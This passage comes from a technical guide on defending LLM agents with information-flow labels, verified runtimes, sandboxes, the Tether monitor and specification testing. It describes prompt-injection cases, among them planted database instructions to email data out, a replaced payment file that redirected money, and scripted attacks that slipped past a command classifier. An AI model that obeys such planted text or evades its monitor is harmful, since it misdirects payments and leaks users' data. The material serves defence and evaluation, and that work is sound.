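d₁ =ₗ d₂ implies g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂),

where =ₗ means that two sets of data agree on everything public. The condition ignores what an observer learns from the choice of calls. If the agent emails a supplier only when the balance is high, the email's arrival reveals something about the balance, and explicit secrecy permits this. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property deliberately. Noninterference, they argue, would in effect forbid any publicly visible tool call after one that may read a secret. Their proof also treats the model as deterministic and leaves out timing. Garby and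 colleagues credit FIDES with a noninterference theorem in one passage, but the FIDES paper doesn't claim one.

In tests with GPT-4o, label checks stopped every real injection in AgentDojo, while 152 succeeded against the simple agent without checks. FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks with checks on, more than the simple agent's 37.5%. Many of the failures were unavoidable under its policies because those tasks required reading a file and following the instructions in it.

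*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends these labels to shell commands. It tracks which files and servers a command reads, joins their labels, and checks the resulting label before releasing any file changes or network requests. On office tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. The paper reports tests but no noninterference proof.

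### When one agent instructs another

A system of several agents can lack control-flow integrity even if each agent has it. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, in which an orchestrator asks one agent to query a database and another to send notifications. The user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

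The first two agents kept the database text away from their planning models. But the orchestrator then put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treats requests as trusted instructions from its user. The notification agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added the email to its program.

The fix is to send instructions and data through separate channels and keep the labels attached to the data. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. If the company splits the invoice agent into a reader and a payer, the reader must never paste invoice text into the payer's instructions.

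### A language for conversations

Garby and colleagues prove noninterference for a whole programming language, called LLMbda, so the theorem covers every agent that someone writes in it. LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which programs apply functions to values. Its additions include:

- `@e` adds the prompt e to the current conversation, gets the model's reply and runs it as code.
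- `fork e` runs e on a copy of the conversation, then restores the original.
- `clear` empties the conversation.
- `assert l e` stops the program unless the label of e may flow to l.

CaMeL and FIDES build the quarantined model into their architecture. In LLMbda a programmer can write one in a line or two:

```
let reply = fork (let _ = clear in
  @("Return the amount due on this invoice: " + invoice))
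in reply.[1]
```

The question goes to the model in an empty conversation. When the answer comes back, LLMbda restores the original conversation, which never contained the invoice. The answer keeps the label U.

Every value has a label. The conversation also has one, which rises to cover anything the program sends. The program has a current label too, which records the data that influenced whether the current line runs. If the model replies with code, LLMbda runs it at the conversation's label. If an email causes the model to write a payment instruction, that instruction runs as untrusted, everything it computes is untrusted, and a payment tool that checks that the account number is trusted will stop. The programmer doesn't have to recognise the attack, and the proof doesn't depend on how the parser reads a hostile reply.

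LLMbda also prevents leaks through untaken branches. If a branch depends on a secret, the program can't send a prompt to a public conversation from inside it, because the absence of that prompt in another run would reveal the secret.

### The noninterference theorem

A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the theorem has to compare probabilities. It must also allow for runs that never finish, including those that a failed check stops. Garby and colleagues call this property termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference.

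In this invented example, an agent's trusted output is either "pay" or "hold". The table gives the probability of each output for three versions of an email.

| Email | Pay | Hold | Doesn't finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Y | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Z | 30% | 60% | 10% |

The theorem allows the difference between X and Y, because both emails could have given 60% and 30% if some of the unfinished runs had ended in "hold". It rules out the difference between X and Z, because a single distribution covering both would need at least 60% for "pay" and 60% for "hold", which add up to more than 100%.

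Formally, let μ₀ and μ₁ give the probabilities of the finished outcomes of two runs, as seen by an observer at level m. If the two starting conversations and programs are indistinguishable at level m, there is an ω such that

μ₀ ≤ ω, μ₁ ≤ ω and the total of ω is at most 1.

So an email can make the agent stall, but it can't otherwise change the trusted outcomes. The statistical distance between the two distributions is at most the average of their chances of not finishing. For X and Y, that limit is 15%, and the actual distance is 5%. If neither run can stall, the distributions must be identical. Garby and colleagues first tried comparing only the runs that finish, but that was the wrong definition. X leads to "pay" in 67% of finished runs and Y in 75%, although the only difference is that some runs stalled.

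The proof constructs ω using a second, imaginary way of running programs, which skips any computation whose label rises above what the observer can see and returns an empty value instead. This version gives each visible outcome at least as much probability as the real version does, because a skipped computation can't stall. It never reads the data in which the two starting points differ, so it gives the same distribution for both, and that distribution is ω.

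### Endorsing untrusted data

Strict noninterference would make the invoice agent useless, since the amount to pay comes from an invoice that a stranger wrote. LLMbda therefore has an exception, `endorse`, which relabels an untrusted value as trusted. A reviewer can search the agent's code for every use of `endorse`.

Endorsement changes only the integrity label. In a second theorem, Garby and colleagues prove that secrets still can't reach public outputs, except for the one-bit leak through stalling, no matter how the program uses `endorse` or which untrusted inputs the attacker chooses. The company could endorse an amount from an email without creating a way for the sender to learn the bank balance. But the integrity guarantee no longer covers the endorsed amount.

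Code that runs as untrusted can't endorse anything, because the result of `endorse` is never more trusted than the code that called it. The one way around this is for the program to endorse an attacker's text and then run it as code, which gives that code full power to endorse more. Garby and colleagues describe a wrapper that marks every endorsed value and prevents it from being endorsed again.

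Another wrapper endorses only values on a fixed list. With n values on the list, the attacker can choose at most log₂ n bits. If the company has 200 registered accounts, that is less than 8 bits, and the money can go only to one of those accounts. The program has to endorse a copy of the value first, then look up the copy and discard it if it isn't on the list. If the program checks the list before endorsing, the check depends on untrusted data, so the endorsement has no effect. Garby and colleagues haven't yet proved a formal bound for this wrapper or specified precisely what the first one guarantees.

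The safest choice for the invoice agent is to endorse the amount but never the account number. A malicious email could then change how much Acme receives, up to €5,000, but not who receives it.

### The interpreter that calls the model

LLMbda's interpreter, which runs agents and calls the language model, is a function written in Lean. The theorems are about that function itself, whereas many other proofs, including Cedar's, are about a model of the software.

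A mathematical function always gives the same output for the same input, but a model called over a network can reply differently each time. Garby and colleagues handle this by fixing the model's replies in advance, as with random draws. They use an oracle, which assigns a reply to each combination of call number and conversation so far. In a real run, Lean replaces the oracle with code that sends the conversation to the model's provider. The proofs hold for every possible oracle, including one that matches the provider's actual replies.

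A third theorem connects the interpreter to the probabilities in the first theorem. If someone draws the book at random from the model's distribution of replies and runs the interpreter, the chance of each result equals the probability that the language's definition assigns to it.

Garby and colleagues believe LLMbda is the first agent runtime with machine-checked security theorems about the executable itself. The verified PocketFlow loop comes close, but Dafny has to translate it to Python before it can run, and its policy covers actions rather than information flow. LLMbda still has a trusted base, including Lean itself and the code that makes the network call.

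The theorem covers one program, but an agent that keeps notes between sessions can store an attacker's text in one session and follow it in a later one. *PerMIT* has Lean proofs for this case. Its protected model receives only endorsed memory, and two runs that differ only in untrusted memory must make the same requests.

### The banking test

Garby and colleagues tested whether an agent can do useful work under these rules by writing one in LLMbda, called Randori, and running it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A failed attempt on real data would leave untrusted text in the conversation and contaminate the next attempt. Randori therefore first tests its program on invented data, with tools that change nothing, until the program runs without errors. It then writes a final program, including any endorsements, before it sees any real data.

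The researchers paired 16 tasks with 9 attacks and ran each of the 144 combinations three times with each of three models, making 1,296 attacked runs. They also reran CaMeL with its policy checks on and off. Some CaMeL runs didn't finish, so its totals are smaller.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 65.0% | 2 of 432 |
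| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0% | 63.4% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 59.5% | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 71.1% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 72.2% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 30.0% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 41.5% | 0 of 357 |

When there are no attacks, Randori completes about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with its checks on. Part of that lead may come from Randori's policies, which Garby and colleagues deliberately made less strict than CaMeL's. Endorsement also helps. Removing it lowered the completion rate without attacks from 75.0% to 62.5% with Qwen and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo.

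They also conclude that Randori matches CaMeL with its checks off, within the margin of error. With only 16 tasks, the margins are wide without attacks, about 20 percentage points either way. The margins are narrower under attack, and with MiMo the two ranges barely overlap, in CaMeL's favour.

The low number of successful attacks is weaker evidence for labels than it looks. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needs a tool that the program for the user's task would never call, so planning in advance is normally enough to defeat it. Only the other 47 test the labels, and Randori resisted the attack in all but 2 of their 423 runs. But CaMeL with its checks off also resisted nearly all the attacks. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and attackers who adapt do much better. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work in which adaptive attacks got past twelve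 recent defences. The theorem is stronger evidence because it covers attacks that nobody has tried.

### The two successful attacks

Both successes involved the same task and attack, with GPT-5.2. The user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment described in it. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Randori's program endorsed the details in the file, and the agent paid the attacker.

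This is consistent with the theorems. The first theorem limits the influence of untrusted data only in programs that don't endorse it, and this program endorsed it. The second still protects secrets when a program endorses data, but the attacker wanted money and didn't need to learn any secrets to get it. Without endorsement, the label check blocks both the attack and the honest version of the task, because both take the recipient from an untrusted file.

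The user had in effect delegated the choice of payee to whoever wrote the file. The CaMeL paper reports the same case in its tests and places it outside its threat model. To refuse the payment, software would have to judge the request suspicious, but a label records only where the request came from. The invoice agent would have the same weakness if it endorsed account numbers from emails.

### Comparing an agent with one that ignores injections

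Dongol proposes a different standard for agents that are supposed to disclose information. Suppose an assistant sends its user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. This violates noninterference, because what a stranger receives depends on private data. Dongol instead compares the assistant with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The assistant is "relatively secure" if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the reference agent.

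Under relative security, an injected "send your calendar" does no extra harm, because an honest meeting request would have revealed the same calendar, but an injected "also include the reset code" is a leak. Dongol proves or refutes relative security for 25 small example agents in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. One general result is that an agent is relatively secure if the monitor removes every tool an injection could call no later than the first untrusted read, and never restores any of them. This assumes that each injection causes a single call and that secrets don't affect when the model obeys it. Removing the tools also rules out any task that needs one of them afterwards.

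If a person approves "the next email", an injection can use up that approval to send private data, and the legitimate reply never goes out. Approving the exact text instead blocks any injected email that differs from it. Even then, an attacker who can see when emails are sent learns whether the private data matches the approved reply, because a match sends the email one step early.

Relative security covers only leaks. It doesn't cover an injection that makes the agent pay the wrong person, so it can't replace a rule about account numbers.

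### Wrong labels, stalled runs and other gaps

The theorems assume that someone has labelled every source correctly and put the right check in front of every sensitive action. If a programmer marks the mailbox as trusted, noninterference still holds, but any email can redirect a payment. Randori's own tools have gaps. Its `send_money` tool requires a trusted recipient, but the tool that schedules a future payment requires only a trusted amount. Under that policy, an account number from a file could end up in a scheduled payment without endorsement. The list of tools also labels file contents as untrusted but doesn't do the same for past transactions, although a stranger can write the subject line of a transfer. FIDES treats those subject lines as untrusted.

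Untrusted data can still make the agent stall. A hostile email may not be able to redirect a payment, but it can cause a failed check that stops the payment. Stalling can also leak information. LLMbda's theorem covers a retry loop written inside the language, but the company may restart the invoice agent from outside the language for each email. If a sender can tell which runs stalled, each email could extract another bit of information.

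The theorem doesn't cover timing, because it compares only final results. It also doesn't cover real tools, because LLMbda's semantics assumes that all data sources are part of the program. In the banking test, the bank was a simulated record, and a Python layer connected it to AgentDojo. Anyone who connects LLMbda to a real bank has to show separately that the connecting code applies the right labels.

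The theorem also assumes that the model's reply depends only on the conversation sent to it. If the provider has a memory feature that carries text between conversations, `clear` doesn't remove everything the model has seen. An email read in quarantine could then influence the planning model's reply, which would still be labeled T.

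## Isolating and observing the programs an agent runs

Some suppliers send the invoice agent scanned or oddly formatted PDFs, and the agent often has to write a short script to extract the text. Suppose the company adds a typed action, convert(i, c), which runs script c on the PDF of invoice i and returns the text. The runtime still checks every payment the model requests, and the containment theorem still holds. But the script is an ordinary program on the company's machine, so if it can read the bank password, it can pay anyone without going through the runtime.

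Complete mediation now depends on whatever confines the script, which may be the operating system, the hypervisor (software that divides one computer into several virtual machines) or the hardware. Even if the model writes a harmless script, the script can become malicious when it opens a PDF that exploits a bug in the conversion library.

The script needs to read one PDF and produce one piece of text. It does not need to read any other file, change anything else or contact a server. The table compares five ways to enforce these limits.

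| Layer | What confines the script | What people have proved | What an owner still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux container | The kernel it shares with the rest of the machine | No proof covers the whole kernel | The kernel and the hardware |
| Small virtual machine | A hypervisor, with a separate kernel for the script | Depends on the hypervisor | The hypervisor, its virtual devices and the hardware |
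| WebAssembly sandbox | A compiler and a host program | Depends on the compiler and host | Any unproved part of them, and usually the kernel |
| AWS Nitro Isolation Engine | A small component beneath the hypervisor | Separation of virtual machines, for core operations | The Rust compiler, the hardware and the operations not yet covered |
| seL4 | A very small kernel | Correctness and separation, down to the binary on some processors | The hardware, boot code, some assembly code and device access to memory |

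None of these makes the extracted text correct. A hostile PDF can still yield "€5,000" where the page shows €50, so the text should keep its untrusted label.

### Containers, small virtual machines and WebAssembly

A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but the program still sends its requests to the host's Linux kernel. A bug in that kernel can break this isolation, as the Copy Fail flaw described earlier did in 2026, so anyone who relies on a container has to count the kernel in the trusted base. According to the University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026), the flaw affected most Linux distributions and let an attacker write four chosen bytes into the kernel's in-memory copy of any file the attacker could read. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) warned that a working exploit was already circulating.

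Lighter sandboxes have the same weakness, because they also rely on Linux to enforce their restrictions. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) confines a process with Linux features available to ordinary users, which avoids the special privileges, disk images and start-up time of containers and small virtual machines. This suits short scripts on a developer's laptop.

A small virtual machine, or microVM, gives the script its own kernel. A script that takes over this kernel still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the bank password. AWS launched a microVM service, Nitro Sandboxes, in November 2026. According to InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026), a customer changes one field in a configuration file, and each workload then runs in its own microVM at no extra charge. The sandboxes can't use a graphics processor directly, which matters if the script reads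 scanned invoices with a vision model.

A microVM doesn't stop a script from sending data over a network connection it's allowed to use. *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation* (Cross, 2026) notes that customers still need separate network rules. The rule for the PDF script is to block all network access.

WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that can affect the outside world only by calling functions a host program provides. This suits PDF conversion well, since the host can provide one function that reads the PDF and another that returns text. However, the sandbox restricts the program only as much as these functions do. If one of them opens any file by name, the conversion script can request the password file.

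seal's *Agent runtime*, the documentation of an agent system, describes using WebAssembly for the agent loop itself. The host checks and logs every call from the loop. The model connections and the rest of the system run outside WebAssembly as ordinary programs, so the host is a large part of what an owner has to trust.

### The AWS Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS uses a small Rust program, the Nitro Isolation Engine, to keep virtual machines separate, and has proved much of it correct. Only this engine has direct access to a virtual machine's memory, processor registers and devices (Saidi, *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*). The rest of the hypervisor has to go through the engine's small interface, so a bug elsewhere shouldn't expose a customer's data. InfoQ (2026) reported in June that servers with AWS's Graviton5 processors were the first in a major public cloud to run verified isolation in production.

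Chong, Dockins and colleagues described the proofs at a 2026 conference. They use the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, and their models and proofs run to about 330,000 lines. The proofs establish three main properties:

- **Functional correctness.** Each verified operation does what its specification requires. It always finishes, and it never causes a memory error.
- **Confidentiality.** Noninterference holds for each virtual machine's private data, except for information that the engine is permitted to release.
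- **Integrity.** An operation on one virtual machine never changes the private state of another.

In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan (2025) announced functional correctness "for all operations", with 260,000 lines of models and proofs. Chong and colleagues later described a narrower scope that includes the core operations for managing virtual machines, power management, some utilities, and part of the handling of memory faults and similar events. They have yet to cover PCI devices and the virtual interrupt controller. The PCI gap matters because cloud virtual machines normally reach their disks and networks through PCI devices.

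The main proofs treat the engine as a program in a restricted form of Rust. According to Mulligan, AWS used two other tools, Iris and Verus, for the locks and barriers that coordinate processors. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) describes Verus as a tool that automatically checks code against a mathematical specification. Saidi says AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs, but until it does, customers have to rely on AWS's account of them.

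These proofs may not apply to Nitro Sandboxes. Sandboxes run on most types of Nitro server, whereas the engine runs on Graviton5 servers. Even on those servers, a proof that one customer's virtual machine is isolated from another's may not cover two sandboxes inside the same customer's machine. Customers should ask AWS which boundary the proofs cover.

Which property is proved matters as much as whether there is a proof. *ACE* (2025) presents an isolation system for small devices with RISC-V processors and proves memory safety for a core part of it. Memory safety rules out errors such as writing past the end of a buffer, but it doesn't by itself show that the software never gives one program's memory to another. Confidentiality and integrity proofs are meant to show that.

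### The seL4 microkernel

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it does only the few jobs that a kernel must do and leaves file systems, network software and most device drivers to separate programs. It controls access through capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies an object, such as a region of memory, and lists what its holder may do with it. A program that starts with no capabilities can reach nothing. The PDF script would get permission to read the memory that holds the PDF and to write to the memory that will hold the text. It would have no capability for the network driver or the bank password, so it couldn't even ask for them.

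The seL4 project has proved that the C code of every verified configuration behaves exactly as its specification requires. Further proofs show that the specification enforces integrity, confidentiality and availability, and that the binary matches the C code. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, users who build the kernel with moderate optimisation don't have to trust the compiler, because an automatic tool checks its output.

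The proofs assume that the hardware, the boot code and some assembly code are correct. They also depend on how devices use direct memory access, which lets a device such as a network card write to memory without going through the processor. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* therefore requires drivers for such devices to be verified, or to run behind a verified component that checks their memory accesses. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing, so a program might learn something about a secret from how long an operation takes.

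seL4's proofs vary by processor. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists functional correctness, security and compilation proofs for 64-bit RISC-V, but only functional correctness for x86-64 and for ARM's hypervisor extensions. A Python program with ordinary PDF libraries expects Linux, so the easiest way to run the PDF script on seL4 is probably in a Linux virtual machine, which on ARM requires the hypervisor extensions.

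Verifying seL4 took a lot of work for such a small program. Kleppmann gives the 2009 figures as 8,700 lines of C, 20 person-years of work and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof and half a person-day per line of C. The proofs have since grown to 1.3 million lines, according to seL4's *Fact Sheet*. The project accepts no code change until the proofs pass, and it reports no violation of a verified property since 2009. An owner who adopts seL4 gets this work for free but has to build or adapt the software around it.

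*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) tries this with teams of agents. To its researchers' knowledge, it is the first work to do so. Each agent and tool runs in its own isolated domain, and an agent must hold a capability before it can call a tool or pass work to another agent. On the AgentDojo benchmark, this cut the success rate of prompt injections from 48% to 7%, and the agents could still complete their tasks.

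The remaining 7% doesn't imply a fault in seL4. If an agent needs a payment tool, it must hold a capability for that tool, and an injection can misuse it. The kernel's proofs guarantee that a program gets only the access its capabilities allow, but not that someone chose the right capabilities. The work is also a research demonstration, so it provides little evidence about running agents on seL4 in daily use.

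### Tether's four steps

Isolation works well for the PDF script because the script needs few permissions. A coding agent is harder to confine because it may need to read private files, run arbitrary programs and contact GitHub in the same task. A fixed list of permissions that allows each of these actions can't stop the agent from sending a private file to GitHub.

*Tether*, from researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities, describes a way to judge a command by its effects rather than its text. The system handles each command in four steps:

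1. **Run.** The command runs in a disposable layer over the real file system. It can read existing files, but its changes go to a scratch folder. A tracer records its system calls, which are its requests to the kernel, and a local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
2. **Infer.** A component called Isolate translates the system calls and network records into a sequence of abstract actions. There are 11 kinds, including read, copy and upload.
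3. **Judge.** A policy engine written in Lean checks each action against the rules, using security labels that it keeps from one command to the next.
4. **Commit or discard.** If the engine allows every action, Tether applies the file changes to the real system. Otherwise it throws them away.

In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless status report to GitHub. It then overwrites the report with a sensitive company inventory and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second.

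The labels explain the difference. Write σ(f) for the label of file f, and τ for the combined label of everything the agent has read. Reading f changes τ to τ ⊔ σ(f). Copying f to g gives g the label of f, joined with the label of g's folder. The rule allows an upload of f to an outside server only if

τ ⊔ σ(f) ⊑ Public.

The inventory's label stays with the data through any number of copies. Dogwood records past events but does not keep a label for each file, so it would need a separate pattern for every length of a chain of copies.

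Isolate can't observe what a program does with data in memory, so if a program reads one file and then writes another, Isolate treats the second as a copy of the first, even if the contents are unrelated. This catches a script that disguises the inventory before saving it, but it also causes false alarms. For example, a search through every file on the machine counts as reading every secret on it.

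A program may need a server's reply before it can continue, so Tether can't hold network requests until the command ends. Instead, it forwards or drops each request based on the actions up to that point. If a later action breaks a rule, Tether can discard the file changes but can't recall a request it has already forwarded. An invoice agent should therefore never make payments through a script, even under Tether.

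### What Tether proves and what its developers tested

The proofs cover the policy engine and its rules. One theorem shows that adding a permissive rule never overrides a refusal, and another shows that a refused action leaves the labels unchanged. The developers also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy they used in their tests. One is that no sequence of allowed actions, however long, sends data labelled Secret to a server outside the local network.

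These theorems concern abstract actions, so they protect real files only if Isolate reports the actions correctly, which nobody has proved. The developers call Isolate a "best-effort prototype", and their trusted base also includes the kernel, the tracer, the file-system layer and the proxy. Their threat model excludes attacks on the kernel, so a flaw like Copy Fail would defeat Tether just as it would defeat a container.

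The first test of Isolate generated chains of file operations, carried out each step by a randomly chosen method, and compared the inferred result with the correct one. In the second, an agent running Gemini 3.8 Flash was told to steal marked files or alter protected ones. As the bugs that these tests exposed were fixed, such as a failure to track hard links (second names for the same file), the agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions. The second test had only ten tasks, and a stronger model might find more gaps.

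The main evaluation replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In some runs the agent did only its assigned job, and in others it also carried out an attack. The developers compared Tether with Auto Mode, Claude Code's command-reviewing classifier, running on Claude Sonnet 5.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, of 344 | False alarms, of 1,590 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
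| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts because it judged the command line, while Tether traced what the scripts did. But the perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action. The developers report that 28.2% of runs on the first benchmark and 22.1% on the second require judgement about content, such as whether an agent has put a harmful change into a file it may edit, which no rule about data flows can settle. Another 36.3% and 71.5% involve databases or background processes, which Tether can block or refer to a person but can't yet analyse. An owner whose agents use databases all day would therefore see an interruption rate well above 4.7%.

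The developers also refined their policy by testing it on benchmark runs, so it may do worse on unfamiliar work. If one run in a thousand contains an attack, a 4.7% false-alarm rate gives nearly 50 false alarms for each real attack. Some false alarms are still useful to a reviewer. In 50 of the 74 false alarms, the agent had edited a protected file that its task didn't ask it to change.

### Choosing a layer

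An owner should start from what the program might do and choose the simplest layer that prevents it.

| Threat | Suitable layer | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty script damages other files | A process sandbox or container | Little slowdown, though someone has to maintain container images |
| A hostile script attacks the Linux kernel | A microVM | Slower start-up and, with Nitro Sandboxes, no direct use of graphics processors |
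| A hostile script has only a simple calculation to do | WebAssembly | Someone has to compile the program and its libraries for it |
| Another cloud customer attacks the company's virtual machine | The Nitro Isolation Engine | Software has to run on Graviton5, an Arm processor |
| An administrator reads the agent's memory | A confidential virtual machine | Extra work to set up keys, which the cloud releases only to approved code |
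| A program with legitimate access to files and the network leaks a secret | Tether or a similar monitor | Slow tracing, false alarms, and no analysis of databases |
| One component of a long-lived device attacks another | seL4 | Drivers and other software often need adapting |

The number of sandboxes that fit on a server can also matter. InfoQ reports a limit of five Nitro Sandboxes per virtual processor, and half the usual computing power on servers whose cores each run two threads. The seL4 project describes its kernel as 2 to 10 times faster than comparable systems, but that comparison of kernels doesn't predict how fast a PDF library will run in a Linux virtual machine on top of one. Tether's tracer slowed its developers' experiments, and they suggest replacing it with a faster one.

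Many owners will need more than one layer. Geiger's *Layered sandboxing for AI agents* (2026) argues that no single sandbox covers every threat from a coding agent, and recommends combining Red Hat's virtual-machine containers with NVIDIA's OpenShell. *Rethinking the confidential cloud through a unified low-level abstraction for composable isolation* (2025) argues that each added mechanism enlarges the trusted base. Which argument holds depends on how the layers fit together. If a container runs inside a microVM, a script has to break both to reach the host, so the second layer helps. But if the microVM protects the files and a separate proxy controls the network, a fault in either one can cause a leak, so the owner has to trust both.

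For the PDF script, it is probably enough to use a fresh microVM for each invoice, which prevents one supplier's PDF from altering the text of another's invoice. The microVM should contain only the converter and one PDF, with no network connection or passwords, and the runtime should delete it after collecting the text. The runtime should also limit the script's time, memory and output length, since a script that never finishes can delay payments even if it stays inside the microVM.

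## Writing rules and testing whether they say what was meant

The company can confine the PDF script, send every payment through the verified runtime and prove that the runtime enforces the daily limit, and still lose money because someone wrote the limit incorrectly. A proof checker rejects a faulty proof, but it accepts a valid proof of the wrong rule. Thousands of people rely on the same compiler and kernel, so one of them will probably notice a fault. Only this company uses its payment rules, so nobody else will find the mistakes in them.

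### Three wrong rules with valid proofs

Suppose the rule is that the amounts in a list called `paid` never add up to more than €20,000, but the programmer forgot the line that adds each payment to the list. The list stays empty, so the rule holds however much the agent spends, as it did with the total that is never updated in the earlier example. Such a rule is vacuous, meaning it is true only because it never applies to anything.

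An impossible assumption has the same effect. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) tested Houdini, an older tool that fills in templates and deletes any condition the verifier refutes. The verifier accepted Houdini's specifications for 94.2% of the methods in one Java set, a higher share than for any language model. But 90.7% of the accepted Houdini specifications that had a postcondition (a condition on the result) also had assumptions that excluded every valid input.

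A rule can also be tautological, meaning that it only restates the code. Suppose the code contains the faulty comparison T < 20,000, and a programmer who has read it writes the rule "before every payment, the day's total is below €20,000". The code satisfies this rule, but the total can still reach €24,000.

An incomplete rule leaves out a case. Suppliers sometimes return money, so suppose the company adds an action refund(S, A), which lowers T by A. The rule still requires only that T is at most 20,000 after every payment. An email then claims that Acme has returned €20,000, the model requests the refund action, and T drops to 0. The agent can now spend another €20,000 without breaking the rule. The rule should also require that the money has reached the bank before a refund lowers T.

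### Writing the rule before reading the code

The finance manager can start by listing harms in ordinary words: the agent pays a stranger, spends too much in a day, or pays the same invoice twice. None of the company's four rules covers paying an invoice twice, which is a good reason to begin with harms instead of existing rules.

The programmer then writes a property for each harm using only the interface, meaning the typed actions, their fields and the outside effects. The daily limit needs a condition on every action that can change T, which here means both pay and refund. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model for similar work. The tool splits a description into small, testable requirements and then searches for constraints missing from the specification.

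Language models seem to write worse specifications when they read the code first. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models descriptions of programming-contest problems, along with C programs that people had written to solve them, and asked for formal specifications. The models weren't told that 903 of the programs were wrong. A faithful specification would make the proof fail for each of these, but each model wrote one for only about a quarter of them. Most of the other specifications had syntax errors, described the problem wrongly or were too complicated to classify. The verifier accepted 33 of the faulty programs against GPT-5.5's specifications. In 27 cases the model had apparently copied the program's mistake, and in the other 6 the specification was too weak.

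One of the correct programs shows why copying the code helps a specification pass the verifier. The problem defines a figure by how each size grows from the previous one, and the program calculates the number of cells as 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given both the problem and the code, it put the step-by-step definition in the specification, and the verifier couldn't prove that the formula matched it. When it was given only the code, it copied the formula, and the verifier accepted the specification immediately.

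Hiding the code completely has a drawback too. For correct programs, the verifier accepted 22.7% of the specifications models wrote from the code alone, but only 9.3% of those written from the description and the function's signature. A proof also needs intermediate facts about loops and memory, which are hard to guess without the code.

The company can settle the property first, then let whoever writes the proof read the code but not change the property. Wang and colleagues tried a weaker separation, in which the models first worked from the description alone but could revise everything later. The number of faithful specifications across the three models rose only from 676 to 680.

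### Examples that the rule must allow or refuse

Someone who knows the business should next write down requests with the right answers.

| Paid so far today | Request | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | Pay Acme €5,000 | Allow |
| €15,000 | Pay Acme €5,000 | Allow |
| €19,000 | Pay Acme €5,000 | Refuse |
| €0 | Pay an unregistered supplier €10 | Refuse |
| €20,000 | Record a €20,000 refund that hasn't reached the bank | Refuse |

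The €19,000 example exposes the rule copied from the code, and the refund example exposes the missing condition. The examples marked "allow" are needed because a rule that refused everything would pass all the others.

To catch the empty list, the examples must include the result of an action. After a payment of €4,500, the total of `paid` should rise by €4,500. The programmer can check whether the rule wrongly accepts a result in which the list hasn't changed.

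Misu and colleagues automate this kind of test for Java. Their tool replaces the body of a method with a fixed input and output, then uses the verifier to prove that the specification accepts or rejects that pair. It tries correct outputs and altered ones, such as a number that is one too high. They applied it to 14,936 specifications that language models and older tools had written and a verifier had already accepted. Of these, 22.7% placed no condition on the result. Only 35.6% accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the altered ones.

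Coding agents can use these scores to improve their work. With them, Codex reached the same standard on 75% of the tasks in one benchmark, up from 60%, and on 41% in another, up from 25%. Codex hadn't seen the final tests. Claude Code improved less, and the verifier accepted fewer of its specifications, because stronger rules are harder to prove.

Each example covers only one request, but a rule's author can also specify whole sets of requests. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) turns written access requirements into "floors", which are requests that the Cedar policy must allow, and "ceilings", which limit what it may allow. The tool calculates both from small pieces that a reviewer, either a person or a language model, has approved. A language model writes the policy only after this approval. If Cedar's automatic analysis finds a mismatch, the model can revise the policy but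 not the floors or ceilings.

### Breaking the program on purpose

The programmer can also add a bug to the program and confirm that the proof fails. For the invoice agent, the programmer might delete the line that records a payment, skip the register lookup, or change the check to T < 20,000. If Dafny still accepts the program, the rule probably has a gap. Some changes are harmless, so someone has to examine each one that Dafny accepts. For example, replacing T + A ≤ 20,000 with T + A < 20,000 only makes the agent stricter, so the safety proof should still succeed.

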